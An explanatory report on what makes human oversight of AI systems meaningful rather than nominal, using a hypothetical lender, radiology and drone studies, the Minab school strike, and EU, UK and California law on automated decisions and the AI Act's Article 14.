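# Meaningful human oversight of AI systems: how to match it to risk and monitor moral considerations

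## What human oversight of an AI system consists of

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that assigned people monitor the system while it is in use and intervene to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Organisations now use AI systems to assess credit risk, flag suspected bleeding in head scans, score recorded job interviews and adjust insulin doses. These systems can become less accurate as conditions move away from the data they learned from, a problem engineers call drift. They can fail in situations nobody planned for, and attackers can manipulate them. They can also treat some people unfairly even when they run exactly as designed. Good design and testing before release remove part of the risk, and oversight deals with the rest while the system is running.

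Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automation in aircraft, nuclear power stations and factories. An attempt at a shared definition of human oversight for AI came out of a seminar held from 29 June to 4 July 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, with participants from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, one that depends heavily on the other safeguards around it.

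### The working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on the seminar's discussions to define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

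Oversight under this definition must be "deliberate", so a clerk who happens to notice an odd result is not an overseer. An organisation has to designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. For the same reason, Langer and colleagues count a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot as a user, not an overseer, even if the patient notices that something is wrong. Oversight is also often "distributed", with an operator watching individual outputs, a specialist reviewing borderline cases and developers following the system's behaviour over time. The word "sufficiently" involves a value judgment. The lawyers at Dagstuhl noted that no legal criterion can determine by itself how much risk reduction is enough.

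The definition measures oversight by its results, so an organisation cannot satisfy it just by naming someone as responsible. The least demanding result it allows is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires a person to notice bad outputs and decide whether to replace them. Synergy requires people to correct the wrong outputs and keep the right ones, ideally so well that people and the system together do better than either would alone.

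### Monitoring, assessing, deciding, intervening

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task from its oversight. In their main medical example, the task is to find acute bleeding in a CT scan of the head. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the scan under the hospital's protocols. Oversight has its own people, working time and often software, such as a program that records diagnoses for later audit.

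Overseers then go round a loop of four steps, which works like a thermostat in that each action changes what the next measurement finds.

1. **Monitor.** The radiologist compares the tool's flags and confidence scores with the image itself, the patient's history and earlier scans.
2. **Assess the risk.** The radiologist judges how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. (The EU's AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk by the same pairing in the European Commission's *Article 3*, its list of definitions.) A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can put a patient through treatment for nothing. Disagreement between radiologist and tool raises the assessed risk and calls for a closer look.
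3. **Decide.** The radiologist accepts the output, rejects it or asks for a second opinion. Doing nothing is one of the options.
4. **Intervene.** The radiologist rewrites the report, moves the patient up the queue or alerts the neurosurgeons.

An override replaces the system's output with a different one. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on oversight, also lists interventions such as disregarding an output, reversing it and halting the whole system.

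Oversight can fail at any step. The information an overseer needs may be missing, late or overlooked. An overseer who sees the problem may lack the authority or a workable way to act on it. Overseers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist may see a faint bright patch on a scan but let it pass because the tool rated the scan clear. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this bias long predates current AI and is well documented in aviation. The Act describes it as relying "automatically" or too much on an output. They find that wording legally convenient but scientifically simplified, because the bias has interacting technical, psychological and social causes, and warning the individual addresses only some of them.

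### Three layers of oversight

A radiologist who checks one scan at a time cannot see that an AI tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, each with its own version of the loop.

In real-time oversight, a person checks individual cases. For example, the reporting radiologist reviews scans as they arrive and corrects any wrong output before it harms the patient.

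In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers look for patterns in aggregated figures every week or month, and after an incident or a software update. They watch for changes in the rate of alerts, clusters of overrides and longer processing times, and they have to tell real drift from random variation. They can have the model retrained, change staff training, restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it.

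In compliance oversight, compliance officers and regulators compare audit findings and reports of harm with the obligations set by medical device law, professional standards and contracts. They can demand retraining or withdraw the tool's certification. In their general description, Gaube and colleagues say this layer monitors in real time, which fits poorly with their radiology case, where it relies on periodic audits and incident notices.

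The layers depend on escalation, which means passing a case or a pattern to someone with the authority to decide on it. Suppose the tool keeps raising false alarms on patients who have recently had brain surgery. The radiologist can overrule each alarm but cannot repair the model, so the pattern has to reach someone who can. Often that person works for the tool's vendor rather than the hospital. The vendor is the provider, which develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

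The evidence for this framework is still thin. Its documentation template has been filled in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology. The exercise exposed a flaw in the hiring case, where two designated overseers might each have left the job to the other. The framework is therefore usable for planning and describing oversight, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that adopt it prevent more harm.

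### Gates and switches

People who write about AI often describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise grave actions, and to machine learning, where human responses are used as training data. As a result, "in the loop" can describe both a worker who tags training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

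In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by what the person causes instead of where the person is. A human is in the loop, as a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop, as a switch, if the process produces a decision when nobody outside it steps in, but the person can prevent, change or override that decision.

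Under required approval, a system that recommends refusing a loan sends the refusal only after an officer agrees. Under a veto window, it sends the refusal after a set time, such as one hour, unless an officer objects. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens place these arrangements at neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, on their scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role differs in kind. If the officer is out sick, applications pile up under required approval and nobody receives a refusal, while under a veto window every refusal goes out, including the wrong ones. An organisation that replaces required approval with a veto window to save time therefore also changes what happens when its staff are absent or overloaded.

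Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee scrutiny, however. An officer who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it is still in the loop, because the process needs the click. Baum and Laux conclude that being in the loop does not make someone an overseer. They reserve that term for a person on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to reduce its risks substantially by stepping in.

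Other papers use "oversight" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the human in the loop as a common form of oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction between gate and switch but understands oversight broadly, as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority over the system's operation or effects. Baum and Laux propose a way to use the words and did not survey how others use them, so nobody has to accept that an approving officer can never be an overseer. Their causal point, that an approval step does not establish that anyone is exercising judgment, holds under either usage.

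One person can also be both gate and switch. The radiologist is a gate for the diagnosis, because the report doesn't count until the radiologist signs it. But the tool reorders the list of waiting scans by itself, so the radiologist is only a switch there, able to step in and change the order. Baum and Laux see a conflict in such double roles, because someone who has to keep the work moving is in a poor position to step back and examine it. When a hospital cannot avoid combining the roles, they recommend an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, and displays that show the radiologist where an independent benchmark gives a different result.

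On-the-loop control also varies in its timing:

- In synchronous oversight, a person can stop or change an output before it takes effect.
- In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews the system's work afterwards and corrects how it will behave in future.
- In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them in the light of what it does, an approach that Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop for AI agents, which pursue a goal by planning and taking a series of actions with tools.

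Review is synchronous if the reviewer can still change a decision before it affects anyone, no matter how many hours have passed since the system made it. For example, a lender has synchronous review if it holds each day's decisions until an officer has gone through them in the evening.

### A lender with 200 wrong decisions a month

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to decide 10,000 loan applications a month, and 2% of the decisions are wrong, meaning they differ from what the lender's own criteria, correctly applied, would have produced. The example is fairly realistic. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, and 55% named the loss of human oversight as a top risk. Firms can use AI to model credit risk without letting it decide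 applications, so the 54% doesn't measure how many lenders automate those decisions.

At the lender's error rate, the system makes 200 wrong decisions and 9,800 right ones each month, and nobody can tell at the time which are wrong. About one in 50 files that an officer opens at random will contain an error. Overriding the system helps if its decision was wrong and the officer's is right. Changing any of the 9,800 right decisions creates a new mistake, so a careless or overconfident officer can leave applicants worse off than if no officer reviewed the files.

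The lender has to choose whether its officers act as gates, who approve all 10,000 decisions, or as switches, who watch and step in. It also needs a team that looks at each month's decisions together, because the 200 errors might fall mostly on people with irregular incomes, which no one could see from a single file. A compliance officer has to check the lending against the law. If the lender bought the system, its developer is the provider and the lender is the deployer, but a lender that built the system for its own use is both.

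The lender needs to know how its officers can catch a good share of the 200 errors without overturning correct decisions. It also needs to know how much oversight the system requires, given how badly a wrong decision harms an applicant and how many files the staff can read carefully. Finally, it needs a way to monitor whether its decisions respect moral considerations, which are facts that count morally for or against a decision, such as hardship, consent or unequal treatment. The system's 98% accuracy doesn't show whether they do, because a refusal can follow the lender's criteria exactly without taking into account that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital.

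## What separates meaningful from nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally in charge of checking a system but in practice cannot or does not change outcomes. The lender could put an officer's name on each of its 10,000 monthly decisions and still send out all 200 wrong ones. Laws and guidelines meant to prevent this usually call for "meaningful" or "effective" oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms and tries to work out what an overseer needs to be effective.

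### Four conditions for an effective overseer

A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it and the person knows which action that is, can carry it out and wants to. Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions from this premise, and an overseer is effective if and only if all four hold.

- Causal power is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which for an overseer means the system, its outputs or the harm they might do.
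- Epistemic access is "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". It includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any course of action open in the situation and then follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. An overseer has to intend to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the other interests at stake.

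Suppose a farm worker who earns nothing from December to February applies to the lender. The system classifies the gap as unemployment and refuses the loan, although the lender's criteria are based on annual income. An officer who meets all four conditions opens the file, finds the seasonal contract and approves the loan instead.

An officer without causal power can still find the contract and click "override", but this has no effect because the refusal went out an hour ago or a manager routinely restores the system's decision. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a pseudo-option, and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work.

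Without epistemic access, the officer can override the decision but sees only a score and the word "refuse", so they have to guess when to do so. Since only one decision in 50 is wrong, overriding at random would create on average 49 new mistakes for every one it corrected.

An officer who lacks self-control has the button and the documents but is in no state to use them. After six hours of files that are nearly all correct, the officer's attention drifts and the contract goes unread. The same happens to people monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer who loses self-control often loses epistemic access too, so the conditions are distinct but not independent.

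Finally, the officer might read the contract and know the refusal is wrong, but let it stand because writing up an override would take ten minutes and the officer earns a bonus for closing files quickly. A prejudiced officer could do more damage by using the override to turn down people the system had rightly approved.

Telling these failures apart matters because they need different repairs. A clearer explanation of the score does not help an officer whose overrides have no effect. Some repairs can weaken oversight as well as strengthen it. Having to justify decisions may make officers more attentive, but they may stop overriding if they must file a report each time.

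The definition is weakest where it relies on the words "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues leave them vague on purpose, because people overseeing a factory robot and people overseeing an admissions tool need different amounts of knowledge and power, and because effectiveness comes in degrees. As a result, the lender can't use the definition to determine whether its officers know enough. For that, it has to measure how many wrong decisions they catch.

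### Reducing harm and keeping someone responsible

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility on most philosophical accounts. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The formula joins two aims, reducing harm and making sure that some person is morally responsible for what happens. The word "meaningful" tends to mix them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, combines them in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), where the definition of effective oversight includes both preventing harm and improving accountability.

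An arrangement can achieve either aim without the other. An officer who knowingly lets the farm worker's refusal stand to protect a bonus is fully responsible for it, but has prevented no harm. If the lender then installs a second, very accurate program that checks each decision and greys out the options it classes as wrong, leaving only one, wrong decisions become rare. But the officer has contributed nothing to that result and could not have changed it, so it makes little sense to hold the officer responsible.

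Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this second arrangement in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Partway through each flight, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant was now in charge. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI assistant greyed out any actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one selectable, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine flights, the correct action was always selectable.

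People who could select only one action, and so had no real choice, made faster and better decisions than those who could select two, four or six. They also felt less morally responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally involved. The researchers found no significant differences in accuracy or felt responsibility among the other three groups, so narrowing the choice from six actions to two didn't measurably improve the drone's safety or reduce people's sense of responsibility.

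Participants in that group could still reject the one action offered, but rejecting it would not have saved the drone, and across all groups people rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues regard rejecting as a pseudo-option. They conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and ask whether the law should require a human at all where safety depends on leaving no meaningful choice.

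The study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience at least one. People with six options could not have prevented that crash any more than people with one, but they still reported more responsibility in the questionnaire straight afterwards. Apparent choice may be enough to make people accept blame. The participants were also not trained overseers, no real drone was at risk, and the simulated assistant filtered without error until the last flight, which few real assistants could match.

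Oversight may also have aims beyond these two. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, adds the hope that a person will bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The legal scholar Melanie Fink distinguishes roles that concern the output, the process and accountability. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports that Fink thinks people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithms but quite capable of giving someone a hearing. An officer who listens to the farm worker may therefore be doing something valuable, even if that officer would be bad at finding errors in files.

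### Twelve mistaken assumptions

Organisations often end up with nominal oversight because they assume the conditions for real oversight are already in place, and seldom because they intend it. The EDPS lists twelve such assumptions about automated decision-making, covering technology, people and how the two interact, and gives an example of each one failing.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
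| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a human | Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in Britain's health service, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not affect human judgment | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when an AI tool gave them a wrong suggestion |
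| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody but frequently followed an algorithm's risk rating |
| The human has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm that the UK exams regulator used to set grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |
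| The human has a workable way to override | Advisers in Polish job centres could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but were overworked, and some managers forbade changes |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a defective system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
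| The human knows what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
| The human is able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 |
| The human has fitting intentions | Australian officials sent out welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

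In many of the examples, one of the four conditions was missing. The Polish advisers formally had causal power but had little in practice. The Basque judges lacked epistemic access, the Uber driver lacked self-control, and the Australian officials in the Robodebt scheme lacked fitting intentions. But even the failures that look personal have organisational causes. US crash investigators faulted Uber's design as well as the driver, because the company had done too little to make sure the driver watched the road, and in Robodebt, management set the targets.

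The examples illustrate the assumptions but can't show how often each one fails, and some fit loosely. The exam regulator's advisory group, for instance, was never in the position of an official reviewing individual grades. Still, the EDPS draws sound practical advice from the Durham case, which is that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The lender would therefore plan for all 200 errors to get through until it has evidence that its officers stop some of them.

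### Moral crumple zones

Nominal oversight can also harm the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, its human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had only limited control. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human.

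Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the pressure readings of another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error, and the wider causes got much attention only later. These included a badly designed control room and managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

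Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects that public accounts singled them out and neglected the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what they could see and do. Elish also writes that operators tend to become "liability sponges", absorbing responsibility that would otherwise have no clear owner. Fink makes a similar point about civil servants, who may be formally responsible for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. Leiden University reports Fink's view that this sets the human up for failure.

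The lender could create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. If each officer has 20 seconds per file and signs every refusal, the farm worker's complaint leads to a named officer who had no realistic chance of finding the contract. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, that officer was not morally responsible for the error, because responsibility requires sufficient knowledge. The manager who set the 20-second limit may well have been. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, so an inquiry can look beyond the officer who signed the refusal.

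### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

A more radical criticism is that requiring human oversight can leave the public worse protected. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green finds that most research suggests people can't do the checking these policies expect, and that by assuming they can, the policies let governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms under a false sense of security.

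One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in such scores, but allowed judges to consider them in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score serves no purpose if it only confirms what the judge would have done anyway, and that it can't improve sentences without influencing them, which is what worried the court. This dilemma is somewhat oversimplified, since a score can influence a judge in some cases without deciding any of them. Green's underlying objection is harder to answer, which is that if the court didn't trust the tool enough for it to be used alone, it needed some evidence that judges could correct it.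 According to Green, there was scarcely any.

Requiring oversight also moves blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green holds that the chief and the vendors, who chose to put such a tool into use, bear more responsibility than the detective. Even if reviewers checked algorithms reliably, those in charge could still blame them.

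Green proposes "institutional oversight" of government algorithms, which would neither ban them nor let them run unsupervised. It has two stages. First, an agency must explain in writing why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency must win approval before using the algorithm.

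Sterz and colleagues answer that the evidence is mixed, since some operators have been documented catching a system's errors, and that it would be rash to dismiss oversight before anyone has clearly defined effective oversight. Green concedes that in one study, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's errors, and that some designs help, such as asking people for their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. But Green doubts that design and training can close the gap. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

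The disagreement is partly about scope. Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so the criticism applies much more to real-time review than to systemic oversight of patterns across many cases. The EDPS also describes Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which accepts much of Green's pessimism and builds on it. Organisations would assume that overseers may be biased or mistaken. They would have to justify using the system, rotate its supervisors and have several of them decide together.

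Green's second stage suits public agencies better than a private lender, which has no electorate to consult, but the first stage applies easily to the lender. Before launch, it would have to show that its officers correct wrong decisions without overturning many right ones. If it couldn't, it would have to improve the system or not use it. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board similarly suggest that checking single outputs is inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, and that firms should assign responsibility for the whole process.

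### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one was American. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that at least 123 children died, while Iranian state media, as quoted by Egypt Independent, put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not released its internal review when Erfan wrote in September, so the account below relies largely on anonymous officials.

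US forces were planning strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture and proposes ways to attack a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can reduce hours or days of planning to minutes.

Press accounts disagree about what failed. Erfan's partisan newsletter summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, but the newsletter's headline singles out over-reliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people instead, arguing that without comparing old and new images, human reviewers had little reason to doubt that the site was military. According to The New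 Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned that the intelligence needed re-checking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

The sources who blame humans and the officials who speak of over-reliance on AI could both be right, because software can process an outdated record as designed and people can still trust the result too much. Which humans are responsible depends on what happened. If the reviewers had only the old information, they lacked epistemic access, and their approval was nominal however carefully they worked. If senior officials saw the warnings and skipped the re-check to save time, they had the knowledge and power to prevent the strike and bear most of the responsibility. If reviewers leaned on Maven because the pace left them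 no time for anything else, the inquiry has to examine whoever set the pace and cut the staff. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that the failures went back years and involved several layers, which is a further reason not to end the inquiry with the last person who approved the target.

US Central Command, which ran the operation, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automated check could give reviewers some of the information they lacked. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform was already producing warnings before the strike, and more warnings will help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them.

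## What the law requires, and of which systems

Laws that require human oversight mostly take one of two approaches. Data protection law gives people rights against decisions in which no human took a real part, so whether those rights apply depends on how much involvement counts as real. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and requires oversight of the high-risk ones, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The lender could fall under both, and complying with one doesn't guarantee compliance with the other.

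### Decisions without enough human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, a law firm's copy of the version the UK inherited, lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

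Article 22 doesn't specify how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule. If a click were enough, any organisation could avoid the rule by hiring someone to click. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, under which human involvement has to be more than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They deal less with whether the reviewer is tired or could lose a bonus.

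The EU's highest court went further in case C-634/21, on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether a person will repay. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA would explain its calculation only in outline. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision and it merely supplied the score. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, the bank could have said that its loan officer made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said that the bank did. The applicant would then have had no Article 22 rights against SCHUFA, the only party able to explain the score.

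Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment more widely, to cover final decisions that rest decisively on an automated one, even if the person responsible has both the formal and the substantive power to decide differently. On this reading, the lender would still be making automated decisions even if its officers had a working override button, because they nearly always follow the system.

Agreement rates alone can't show whether officers are reviewing the lender's decisions. Officers who made no mistakes would agree with the lender's system 98% of the time, since it is right 98% of the time, and officers who never read a file would agree 100% of the time. To tell them apart, a court would have to look at what the officers read, how long they took and which decisions they changed.

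### The Uber cases

Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so Dutch courts and regulators have applied Article 22 to its drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Laux and Ruschemeier think an outsider can rarely prove whether a human really made a decision. The Amsterdam ruling eases that problem because Uber had to produce the evidence.

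In a larger case, drivers got no human review at all, according to the Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with a collective complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL. The fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

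Uber has appealed. According to a report carried by Euronext, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The courts may therefore have to decide what Uber's staff did as well as what Article 22 requires.

Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber had built the system itself, and that Article 22 doesn't follow the AI Act's division between developers and deployers. The duty falls on whoever is responsible for the decision, so a lender that bought its system could not pass it on to the vendor.

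### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

- Article 22A puts the missing word into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.
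- Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent, or else a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.
- Article 22C allows most other automated decisions but requires four safeguards. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations, give them human intervention if they ask for it and let them contest the outcome.
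- Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, declare that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). The lender could now refuse UK applicants automatically without first finding an exception, but applicants would have to catch more of its 200 errors themselves.

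Article 22B also creates a difficulty for the applicant who missed two payments while in hospital. A system that ignores health data can refuse the loan automatically but cannot take the hospital stay into account. Giving the system the hospital record would let it make allowances, but the lender would then face tighter limits on automating the decision. The simplest solution is to have a person read such files, but the lender must first identify them.

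The same statute contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. A veto window provides that opportunity even if nobody is watching, so a decision with one would not count as entirely automated. For the police, the statute uses the word "meaningful" and covers only adverse decisions. Officers may skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

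Organisations still lack settled guidance on what "meaningful" requires. The regulator, the ICO, published a draft for consultation on 31 March, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), but in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The impact assessment accompanying the draft (ICO, 2026) found evidence that organisations were applying meaningful involvement inconsistently.

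Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that putting a person in the loop doesn't by itself make human involvement meaningful (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

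An officer who sees the system's refusal before opening the file may struggle to meet the committee's standard, however competent they are. The standard is also only a recommendation. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and objects that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers who are less able to prevent harm.

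California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it prohibits employers from disciplining or firing someone solely on the basis of an automated system. If they rely primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) objects that this person may be checking the system against its own data. A manager who checks a low productivity score only against that same score has not corroborated it, so the law's value will depend on whether courts require independent evidence.

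### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, hiring, policing, migration and the courts. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Annex III includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, such as the lender's. An old-fashioned statistical scorecard may not count as AI, in which case the Act would not cover it. Laux and Ruschemeier think SCHUFA's scoring system probably falls outside the Act for this reason, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies to it.

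Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, has five paragraphs.

1. **Design.** Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with suitable interface tools. If the lender's officers see only a score and the word "refuse", the fault lies first with whoever designed the screen.
2. **Purpose.** Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is particularly meant for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their work. An officer who protects only the lender's profits isn't serving this purpose.
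3. **Proportionality.** The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. **Abilities of the overseer.** As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits and spot anomalies, to remain aware of automation bias, and to interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state.
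5. **Two people.** If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

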